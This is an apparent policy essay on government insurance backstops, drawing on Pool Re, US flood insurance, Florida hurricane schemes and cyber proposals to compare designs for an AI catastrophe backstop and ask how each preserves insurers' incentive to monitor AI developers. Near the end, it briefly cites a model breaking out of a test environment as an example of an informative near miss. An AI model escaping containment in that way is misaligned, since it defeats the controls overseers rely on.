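For most of Pool Re's history, insurers could sell terrorism cover without forming a view of any client's risk. They were free to set their own prices, but Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018) explains that they tended to charge Pool Re's price plus a small addition for the risk they kept. Pool Re set its price by zone, with central London in one and other big cities in another (Insurance Journal, 2020).

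Pool Re, the British terrorism scheme, seems to have drawn in private money while discouraging insurers from learning about the risk. But insurers knew little about terrorism to begin with, and without Pool Re many might have stopped selling the cover.

The contracts Pool Re introduced in April 2025 require more of insurers. Pool Re used to reinsure policies one by one, but it now pays when a member's total losses for the year exceed a level the member has chosen, so each member has to decide how much it can afford to lose. Pool Re helps by supplying threat analysis and pricing tools, and it has modeled attacks on places where members have large concentrations of property. Its specialists have built a database of attacks and a way to score sites by terrorists' intentions and abilities instead of by property value.

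So the scheme did build expertise, mostly inside Pool Re. One team can serve more than 100 insurers, so they don't each have to pay for their own. Members have been willing to keep more risk, which suggests they find the analysis useful. It is less clear whether they could do the analysis themselves if Pool Re closed.

Pool Re has tried to reward security with a premium discount since before 2018. That year it raised the discount from 2.5 to 5 percent and introduced an online self-assessment. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the discount was for clients with "proven and effective" protections. It rose to 7.5 percent in 2020 and had reached 10 percent by 2022 (Pool Re, 2022). At that rate, a business paying £20,000 a year for terrorism cover would save £2,000, which would justify filling in the form but would not pay for many barriers or guards. The discount also relies on clients to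 describe their own security, as cyber insurers' questionnaires do.

Closer inspection is rare. Pool Re's specialists completed six risk-management projects for large or high-profile clients in 2025–26. A new law on protecting public premises, which owners must follow from 2027, could affect many more buildings. If the security industry creates a rating of how well a site complies, Pool Re's chief underwriter thinks insurers might use it. Insurers would then be basing premiums on compliance with a government standard.

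### Flood insurance below cost

American companies sold flood insurance from 1895 to 1927, but that market had largely vanished before Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Flood Insurance*. The program therefore didn't displace a working market, though it could have stopped one from returning.

Congress intended most of the US flood insurance program to be free of subsidies. Van Doren (2022) told the Senate that a 1966 task force had expected to subsidize existing high-risk buildings for about 25 years, yet the subsidies remained after half a century. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* reports that the program took in $60 billion in premiums over 50 years and paid $96 billion in costs. The program owes the Treasury $22.5 billion.

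Prices below cost can keep private insurers out however good they are at assessing risk. Suppose a house by a river suffers an average of $3,000 of flood damage a year, and a private insurer would need $4,000 to cover claims and expenses. If the government charges $2,000, nobody will buy the private policy. Now suppose a house on higher ground would cost a private insurer $400 a year, but the government charges $700 because it prices the whole area alike. A private insurer can win this client, leaving the government with the house by the river. (These figures are invented.)

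A 2017 modeling study found that between 42 and 95 percent of homes in the less dangerous of the high-risk flood zones in three states could pay less for private cover than for federal cover (Insurance Journal, *Study Shows Many Homeowners Would Do Better with Private Flood Insurance*, 2017). Yet few homeowners had switched, so the federal price can't have been the only obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Flood Insurance and the National Flood Insurance Program* lists several others, including uncertain regulation, the difficulty of assessing flood risk, and a rule that barred companies that sold federal policies from also selling competing private ones.

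The federal flood program also had no authority to buy private reinsurance until Congress passed laws in 2012 and 2014, according to *Public-Private Partnership in the Management of Natural Disasters* (2020). But it sold policies only in communities that had adopted rules for building on floodplains, a safety condition that no private insurer could have imposed.

### What happened when prices rose

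In October 2021 the National Flood Insurance Program began basing premiums on each property's own flood risk, under a reform called Risk Rating 2.0. Premiums for existing customers couldn't rise more than 18 percent a year in most cases, so many still pay less than their risk justifies.

Clark (2026), in a presentation for the broker Marsh, reports that private residential flood policies rose 106 percent between 2021 and 2025, while federal policies fell by about 11 percent. *Private Flood Insurance Data* (2026), from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, lists 683,000 private residential and commercial policies at the end of 2025. There were probably about 100,000 more, which one company misreported. An analyst quoted in National Mortgage News' *Private flood insurance growing as federal coverage recedes* says the federal price change made private insurers more competitive.

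Other changes helped too. The number of private flood insurers rose from 47 in 2016 to 198 by 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *U.S. Private Flood Market Growing, Especially Commercial Property*. The reform began only in late 2021, so it can't explain the growth in most of those years. Regulators made mortgage lenders accept more private policies from 2019, and flood models improved.

Private insurers don't seem to have replaced all the lost federal cover. The federal program had about 5 million policies in 2021, so an 11 percent fall means about 550,000 fewer. Clark estimates that 70 percent of private policies are residential, which implies that private insurers added between 250,000 and 280,000 residential policies. Even if every new private customer had left the federal program, private insurers would have replaced only about half of the lost policies. This is a rough calculation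 from two sets of data, and some private policies offer much less cover than others.

Total premiums from private residential flood policies rose only 47 percent while the number of policies doubled, so the average premium fell by nearly 30 percent. Private insurers may have been competing harder, selling smaller policies or choosing safer homes. Carrier Management (2024) gives some support for the last explanation. In 2023, claims and expenses used up 32 percent of private flood insurers' premiums, compared with 90 percent for federal policies, though one good year could produce such a gap by luck. Private insurers also had a smaller share of the market in Florida and other hurricane states than in the country as a whole.

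The best evidence on the reform itself concerns people who stopped buying federal cover. A study led by Jesse Gourevitch, an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, estimated that the reform reduced existing policies by 5 to 13 percent and new ones by 11 to 39 percent, with the largest falls where premiums had risen most. Poorer areas lost relatively more policies. But the study didn't examine whether those who left had bought private insurance (Claims Journal, 2025). Some may have moved to private insurers that the federal scheme had crowded out, and others may now have no flood cover.

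A direct test of crowding out would follow individual homes and record which insurer, if any, covered them before and after their federal price changed. Resources for the Future, a research institute that interviewed 63 insurers, brokers and others about the private market, found that no national database recorded which companies sold residential flood cover and on what terms. Until someone collects that information, the flood program supports only the conclusion that raising a public price toward cost gives private insurers room to grow, though they choose which risks to cover.

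### Can a public insurer shrink?

Florida has two public schemes for hurricanes. Citizens Property Insurance sells policies to owners who can't find affordable private cover. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which the state created in 1993 after Hurricane Andrew, sells reinsurance that home insurers have to buy. Both charge premiums, and both can add surcharges to other Floridians' insurance if a storm costs more than they can pay.

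Citizens has shrunk dramatically, but not for good:

| Date | Citizens policies (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.5 million |
| End of 2019 | 440,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | 1.4 million |
| End of 2024 | Under 1 million |

The first decline came during a lucky period, when no hurricane struck Florida between 2006 and 2015 and reinsurers had plenty of capital. Citizens raised its prices gradually and let private companies take over its policies in batches. Then storms and lawsuits became more expensive, several private insurers failed, and their customers went back to Citizens, which was cheaper than many of its rivals because its yearly price increases were limited. It began shrinking again after lawmakers curbed lawsuits in 2022 and stopped customers from staying with Citizens if a private insurer offered cover for no more than 20 percent extra.

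The Catastrophe Fund followed a similar path. In 2007 the state let insurers buy up to $12 billion of additional cover from it. Lawmakers began phasing out this layer in 2009, and it was gone by 2014. In 2022, when private reinsurance was scarce, they created a temporary $2 billion layer and charged insurers nothing for it.

Florida can therefore shrink its public cover on a published timetable, at least in good years, but it has found it much harder to stay out of the market after bad ones. A private insurer that takes over Citizens policies and the clients who hold them both know that the state will probably take the clients back if the insurer fails. Both therefore have less reason to check that the insurer has enough reinsurance.

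In *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026) draw three principles from existing programs: price the risk, target market failures and maintain credibility. Florida's experience suggests that maintaining credibility is the hardest, because a government has to keep its promise to withdraw when voters most want it to return.

### The same dispute over cyberattacks

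The United States is now having a similar debate about catastrophic cyberattacks. In May 2026, the think tank FDD repeated its call for federal cyber reinsurance and asked the Treasury to recommend a separate program to Congress. Its submission, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), adds that AI tools that find software flaws are worsening accumulation risk.

Under FDD's plan, the government would pay only when cyber losses across the whole industry passed a set level. Each insurer would have a deductible and a co-pay share, and the law would cap total federal payments. Unlike the terrorism program, the plan wouldn't require officials to certify who was responsible. The actuaries' professional body sees that requirement as a weakness of the existing law. The Federal Insurance Office quotes the actuaries' warning that attackers are hard to identify and that an official answer could take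 a long time.

FDD wants to recover federal money through surcharges after a payout, at least in the early years, because nobody has enough data to set a premium. Pool Re shows that a government can charge in advance for a poorly understood risk and improve the price later. BENS, a group of business executives, favored Pool Re's approach in an earlier proposal, *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024), with private insurers bearing most of the risk and no net cost to taxpayers.

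Like Schwarcz and Wolff, FDD complains that insurers rely on clients' own answers about security. It adds that insurers seldom use claims to hold clients to those answers. A backstop alone wouldn't fix this. FDD would require insurers to share anonymized claims data as a condition of joining the backstop, which could show which protections work even if insurers never inspect their clients.

State regulators told the Treasury that the cyber market is not showing "the kind of broad availability issue" that followed September 11 (NAIC, 2026). American insurers sold about $7.1 billion of cyber cover in 2024, across 4.3 million policies. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, acknowledged that widespread attacks are hard to insure but said private solutions were already developing.

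FDD treats a 7 percent fall in premiums in 2024 as a sign of trouble. The Federal Insurance Office attributes the fall largely to lower prices, and cites a Fitch estimate that premiums grew by nearly 11 percent in 2025 as insurers sold many more policies. Falling prices and rising sales look more like competition than a shortage, so the regulators' explanation is more convincing for ordinary attacks.

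They have a weaker case on catastrophes. The broker Aon told the Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or limit cover for widespread infrastructure failures and attacks by foreign states. American cyber policies together cover at most $1.9 trillion, compared with $159 trillion for the property policies in the terrorism program. But FDD's plan would cover only risks that insurers already accept, because FDD doesn't want to force them to cover risks they can't model. Many of the exclusions that Aon describes could therefore remain even with the backstop.

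Congress has so far focused on renewing the terrorism program. Hermann, in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, notes that the House bill largely keeps the 2019 law's structure and questions whether that structure could work for a catastrophic cyberattack. A committee unanimously backed renewal in September 2026, but Senator Elizabeth Warren considers cyber risk unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

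## Which backstop designs leave a reason to monitor AI developers

Someone has to pay for any further damage once losses from an AI disaster are already very large, and that party has a reason to monitor the developer beforehand. The main proposals assign this cost, and so the job of monitoring, to different parties.

Under a copy of the US terrorism program, the state would pay most of a very large loss and the insurer would pay a fifth. Under a layered scheme, the state would pay only after the AI industry's own money had been used up. In a mutual, developers would insure one another. Under a direct state indemnity, the state would cover developers without private insurers and charge each one a fee based on its risk.

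In the running example, whose figures are invented, monitoring a developer costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 million a year to society if the accident would cost $10 billion, and $200 million a year if it would cost $100 billion.

| Design | Who pays the next dollar above $10 billion | Yearly value of monitoring, $10 billion loss | Yearly value of monitoring, $100 billion loss |
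|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the terrorism program | The state (80 cents) and the insurer (20 cents) | $5.6 million to the insurer | $41.6 million to the insurer |
| Layered scheme with a $20 billion pool | All developers, through the pool | $1 million to the insurer and $19 million to the pool | $1 million to the insurer and $40 million to the pool |
| Mutual selling $2 billion policies, without a backstop | The developer at fault, then its victims | $4 million to the mutual | $4 million to the mutual |
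| State indemnity with a fee that tracks risk perfectly | The state | $20 million to the developer | $200 million to the developer |

The table makes every design look better than it would be in practice because it assumes everyone can pay what they owe and the state can measure risk.

### Copying the terrorism program

With a $1 billion deductible and a 20 percent co-pay on losses above it, the insurer would owe $20.8 billion after a $100 billion accident. Monitoring would be worth four times what it costs. But few insurers could pay $20.8 billion. An insurer with $5 billion of capital would go bankrupt after any accident costing more than $21 billion, so its owners would gain only about $10 million a year from monitoring, however large the accident.

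An exact copy of the terrorism insurance program would give insurers less reason to monitor developers, because the program sets an insurer's deductible at 20 percent of its premiums. A specialist AI insurer that collected $200 million a year in premiums would have a deductible of only $40 million, and the state would start paying once losses passed that amount. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a fixed dollar deductible for each developer an insurer covers.

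### Putting the industry's money first

CSIS prefers an AI backstop modeled on the nuclear scheme. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, AI companies would jointly fund a pool in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay only above that. These figures are placeholders, which CSIS credits to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues give about $500 million and $13 billion as the sizes of the nuclear layers, and they label the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative.

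If the AI version included a guaranteed federal layer, it would be more generous than the nuclear scheme it is modeled on, which guarantees almost no public money for accidents at large reactors.

For a $10 billion accident, the layered scheme preserves the whole $20 million incentive to monitor, but it splits $19 million of it among competitors. If five developers shared the pool equally, monitoring any one of them would save each $3.8 million a year, so none would pay $10 million for it alone. They would need a joint inspection body, which the pool doesn't create by itself.

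Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a version that puts more of the loss on the developer at fault, which would pay until it ran out of money before the others covered the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay a failed insurer's customers. Developers would have more reason to put pressure on a competitor if they suspected it had become reckless because others would share its losses.

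Bankrupting the developer at fault could interrupt useful safety work, or let a less careful company buy its models and hire its staff. Friedman therefore considers making the other developers pay before it fails, perhaps as a loan to it. A loan would keep the developer in business and still leave it to cover the losses, if it later earns enough to repay.

Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a developer that spent heavily on safety would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. The formula would give developers more reason to stay small than to be careful.

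Under the layered scheme, the incentive to monitor is weakest for losses above the pool's limit. Suppose better emergency controls could limit a $100 billion disaster to $50 billion. Either loss would empty a $20 billion pool, so neither the insurer nor the developers would save anything by paying for the controls. Under a copy of the terrorism program, an insurer that could afford its share would save $10 billion. If the layered scheme's pool also owed 10 percent of losses above its limit, the pool would save $5 billion. At a 0.5 percent yearly chance of disaster, that saving is worth $25 million a year.

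Beyond some point, a larger possible loss may not make anyone more careful. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that setting the cap on a developer's liability well above $200 billion would mainly reduce how much the developer does and add little to its care. This is an educated guess, but even if it is right, a $20 billion pool is only a tenth of that amount.

### A mutual that developers own

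In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Kvist, who all work for the AI insurance start-up AIUC, proposed a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their safety research. One of their complaints about ordinary lawsuits is that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual that investigated its members' accidents could use the findings to change its standards.

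Trout's earlier article explains how the government could get developers to form a mutual. It would require them to buy about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover and forbid them from using their own captive insurers. If they didn't organize a mutual, it could force insurance companies to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when the normal market fails. Trout expects the association to charge developers much more than a mutual would, since a mutual returns its surplus to its members. The threat of an association would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual.

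Trout also expects the mutual to monitor better. Its members know the technology, could lend it engineers, and would share the savings from safety research. An association of outside insurers would also specialize in AI catastrophes, but it would have to hire or train most of its experts.

A mutual can have specialized knowledge but little money at stake. One that sold $2 billion policies would gain only $4 million a year from the monitoring in the example. It might still pay for the monitoring if the same tests prevented enough smaller accidents. It would have a much stronger reason to monitor if it also managed the $20 billion pool, because it would then bear the first $20.5 billion of a loss on its members' behalf.

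An obvious objection to a mutual is that the developers it is meant to discipline would control it. They could vote for low premiums, weak standards or a lenient review of an accident that might have happened to any of them. If one or two members supplied most of the capital, the mutual could resemble their captive insurer. It might also set standards that were expensive for new competitors to meet but did little for safety.

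Trout would require the mutual insurer to have a high financial strength rating, to help it resist pressure to underprice the risk. This requirement would do less to prevent poor safety. A rating agency assesses whether the mutual can pay claims, and the mutual could satisfy it by raising more capital without imposing new requirements on its members. Outside reinsurers would give stronger protection if they had enough money at stake to demand their own inspections. Trout and colleagues consider partnerships with reinsurers critical, but don't expect them to supply most of the money.

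Developers would also need permission to cooperate. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. A narrow exemption could let developers share incident reports and inspectors but not discuss prices or release dates.

### A fee set by experts

The direct state indemnity that Trout proposed in 2024 would charge developers a fee for each large training run. The government would pay for disasters, so it needs a way to estimate a risk that developers understand better than it does. Trout's answer is a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It would work roughly like this:

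1. An agency asks a panel of experts, including people from the developers, how likely a particular disaster is if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing power.
2. Each expert also predicts how the rest of the panel will answer.
3. The agency pays experts more if their answer is more common than the panel predicted.
4. It combines the panel's probabilities with an estimate of the damage from each disaster to set the fee.

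In simplified form, the part of the score that rewards an expert's answer is

log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose 30 percent of the panel says the yearly chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but the panel had predicted that only 20 percent would. That answer scores log(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41. The opposite answer scores log(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13, because it was less common than predicted, even though most of the panel gave it.

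This scoring method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who is worried about a disaster will usually expect more colleagues to be worried than an unworried expert would. The worried expert therefore expects the panel to underestimate how common that view is, so an honest answer has the best expected score. This holds only if the expert believes most of the others are answering honestly too.

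Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, filling most of the panel with independent experts, and fining anyone who colludes. A developer might also exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees, though the score would give it some reason not to.

If the fee tracked risk perfectly, this would be the only design in the table that gave anyone the full $200 million incentive to prevent a $100 billion disaster. But perfect tracking would be hard to achieve. Trout's sample question is about a model trained with a certain amount of computing power, regardless of who trains it or how carefully. Two developers running training jobs of the same size could therefore get the same fee, and neither could lower it by hiring inspectors. To reward better precautions, the agency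 would have to ask about each developer separately, and the panel would need to know enough to tell them apart.

Honest experts can also all be wrong. The scoring method rewards them for reporting what they believe, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect a model. Trout counts this as an advantage, because a developer can reveal how risky its work is without handing over secrets, and a survey costs less than inspections. However, outside experts would have little evidence to judge by when a developer trained a new kind of model in private. The state could give them inspection reports, but it would then have to pay for much of the monitoring that the survey was supposed to replace.

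Trout would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add the most money to projects with many supporters. This could pay for research that no developer would fund alone, even if the fees were inaccurate. Trout says existing studies of the survey and the matching formula fit the theory, but that both methods need more testing.

### Raise the attachment point or the co-pay?

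The insurer in the example would pay for the $10 million monitoring program if it stood to lose at least $5 billion in a $10 billion accident. If the backstop copied the terrorism program, lawmakers could achieve this by raising the deductible from $1 billion to $3.75 billion or the co-pay share from 20 percent to about 44 percent.

The higher deductible and the higher co-pay share have the same effect on the value of monitoring for a $10 billion accident. For a $100 billion accident, monitoring is worth $46 million a year to the insurer with the higher deductible and $90 million with the higher co-pay share. A co-pay share is therefore the better way to give the insurer a reason to help prevent the worst accidents, provided the insurer can afford to pay it.

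The main objection to a high co-pay is that private insurers may be unwilling to cover most of it. After the $100 billion accident, the insurer would owe $45 billion, but Trout expects private insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover to a developer somewhere above $500 million. Most of the co-pay would then give insurers no added reason to monitor. Developers could bear part of it through a pool and spread their payments over several years, as nuclear operators would, but several of them might be short of money after a disaster that frightened their investors.

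A high attachment point helps monitoring only if someone covers the losses below it. If public cover began at $20 billion, private insurers stopped near $500 million and the law created no pool or mutual, developers would be uninsured for almost everything in between.

Insurers and developers would also have good reason to lobby for a lower attachment point. Cutting the deductible from $3.75 billion back to $1 billion would shift $2.2 billion of a $10 billion loss to taxpayers. A handful of companies would share that benefit, while each taxpayer would barely notice the cost.

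The record on this kind of lobbying is mixed. Congress has made the US terrorism program less generous to insurers since 2002, but Florida gave insurers a free layer of hurricane reinsurance when private cover became scarce. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign that the insurance lobby had influenced them. Those reforms concerned the rules for suing companies, so the study is weak evidence of what insurers and AI developers could achieve together when asking for public money. Lobbying is probably most dangerous just after a disaster, when insurers are leaving the market and Congress wants them back quickly.

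### Charging for public cover

Charging insurers for the public layer could restore the incentive to monitor that the layer takes away. In the $10 billion example, $14.4 million of the yearly saving from monitoring goes to the state. If the state cut the insurer's fee by that amount whenever the insurer monitored the developer, monitoring would again be worth the full $20 million to the insurer. A flat fee of the same size would protect taxpayers but give the insurer no further reason to monitor. A fee that varied only by broad category, like the zones that Britain's terrorism pool used, would not give the insurer a further reason either.

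The objection is that nobody knows the right price, or how much a given precaution should change it. Trout's survey is one possible source of this information. For its proposed catastrophe bonds, AI Frontiers suggests another source, an independent index that would score each developer's safety practices and controls. A developer with a poor score would pay its bond investors a higher rate. A government could use the same kind of index to set its fee.

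The bonds would be too small to replace a public layer. AI Frontiers assumes that a bond would lose an average of 2 percent of its value a year, and that investors would want 10 to 14 percent a year for taking on such an uncertain risk. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is 5 to 7 percent of the $7.2 billion that the state would bear in the example. Still, an investor who could lose money might notice that the index had given a careless developer a good score, an error that a public agency relying on the index alone might miss.

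Political pressure can also make the price too low. An agency would find it awkward to tell a leading American developer that its fee had tripled because experts had become more worried. If the agency kept the fee down instead, the cover would become a subsidy again, and the low fee would make the risk look smaller than it is.

### Safety conditions for entry

Where nobody can set an accurate price, the government can make safety measures a condition of cover. It could require a developer to let its insurer test unreleased models, report serious incidents to the insurer within days, and reopen its policy before a major new training run. The insurer could then monitor the developer and draw its own conclusions. The government could also refuse to reinsure captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, so that a developer couldn't meet the conditions by inspecting itself.

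CSIS wants licensed outside verifiers to do some of this checking. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 allowing the state to license up to five verifiers in a trial starting in July 2027. CSIS argues that verifiers would complement insurers, because an insurer that relied on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk.

This depends on what the developer gets for passing verification. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would presume a verified company not liable for the harms its verification covered. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence of misconduct or concealment. If victims rarely won, the insurer would rarely pay and would have little reason to check the verifier's work. Trout and colleagues warn against a law that grants blanket immunity to anyone who meets a standard, because it would replace liability insurance with something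 cruder. A backstop avoids this problem if it rewards verification with access to public cover and leaves liability unchanged.

The main objection to entry conditions is that they can turn into a checklist. The government would write them for the models it knew about, and developers would have little reason to do more. Enforcing them is also awkward, because a developer that fails them may be the one most likely to cause a disaster, and expelling it would leave its victims without cover. The state could instead pay the victims and recover the money from the developer, which would keep the threat of losing cover credible as long as the developer could repay it.

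### A duty to share data

A backstop could require insurers to report their AI claims and inspection findings. It could also require them to report the estimates of hypothetical disasters that Carpenter wants the government to collect.

An insurer that has to share its findings with competitors may investigate less. If one insurer spends $10 million testing a model and every rival gets the results for free, the rivals can offer the same developer a cheaper policy. Trout and colleagues think insurers would lose less from sharing than they fear, because AI changes so fast that private data soon goes out of date. The government could let an insurer keep its detailed test results private for a year or two and immediately share only basic facts about incidents. This would delay some useful warnings, so the delay shouldn't apply to dangerous flaws that other developers' models might also have.

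Developers will worry more about lawsuits. CSIS proposes protecting incident reports from use in court and from public records requests. Insurers might then learn more, but victims and independent researchers could lose access to evidence of carelessness. A law could protect the report itself while letting victims obtain the underlying records from the developer.

### Defining an AI catastrophe

Insurers can't work out their stake in an accident unless they know when the state will pay. CSIS wants the law to specify the kinds of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers payment, and the official who decides. It points to the drug company Merck, which spent years disputing with its insurers whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024.

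Covered accidents are easier to identify under the nuclear scheme because the reactors' locations are known. Companies run AI models inside millions of business processes, and after an accident it may be unclear whether the model, the customer's software or an attacker was responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* suggests several possible tests, including the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, and whether the accident involved critical infrastructure or dangerous weapons. Its definition also includes events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but didn't. A backstop wouldn't pay much for these near misses, but including them would let insurers and officials investigate before anyone had suffered a large loss.

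Lawmakers would also have to decide whether losses caused by one developer or by the whole industry should trigger the backstop. Using an industry total avoids arguments over whose model was to blame. But AI Frontiers, discussing the same choice for bonds, warns that this can weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because developers share the cost of failures. A trigger based on one developer's losses is better for monitoring, even though it will lead to more disputes.

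### Withdrawing on a schedule

Trout would give the state scheme an expiry date, or make private companies bear more of the risk over time. A rising deductible seems more useful than a sudden end. If the deductible started at $1 billion and rose by $500 million a year, its sixth annual increase would take it past the $3.75 billion needed to justify the monitoring program. Insurers would know in advance that they would need to hire inspectors, and could spread the cost over several years.

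The US terrorism program and Florida's hurricane schemes give insurers good reason to doubt such promises. If insurers expect Congress to cancel the increases, they won't prepare for them, which will give Congress a reason to cancel. The risk from AI may also grow faster than the deductible. If the loss from a plausible accident grew from $10 billion to $50 billion over the same six years, the insurer would pay more, but its share of the loss would stay about the same, going from 28 percent to roughly 26 percent.

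The state could shrink its backstop as private cover grows, rather than on fixed dates. The federal indemnity for nuclear operators shrank automatically in this way, so Congress didn't have to vote for each reduction. But insurers can delay the state's withdrawal by not offering more cover. Reducing the backstop a little every year, and by more when private capacity grows, would limit how long they could delay it.

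### Building the incident database first

CSIS wants an incident database set up before any backstop. Companies would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses to an aviation database run by NASA. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Illinois already has a law, signed in July 2026, that gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

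CSIS also wants insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether they cover AI. Lloyd's of London made its insurers do this for cyberattacks starting in 2020. Together, the reports and declarations would show which losses insurers already cover, so Congress could set the attachment point above those losses. Both would be valuable even if Congress never created a backstop.

But insurers may learn little about catastrophes from ordinary incidents. An insurer could use ten thousand reports of chatbots inventing refund policies to price coverage for that mistake, but the reports would hardly improve its estimate of the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, would be more informative, but developers have the most to lose by reporting them.

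Waiting for data is also risky, because a disaster could come first and insurers could withdraw coverage, as many did after September 11. Congress could prepare by agreeing on the deductible, the co-pay share and the entry conditions while it collects the data, and voting on the public money later. Companies would then know what they would have to do under a backstop, though many would also take the draft terms as a sign that the money was coming.
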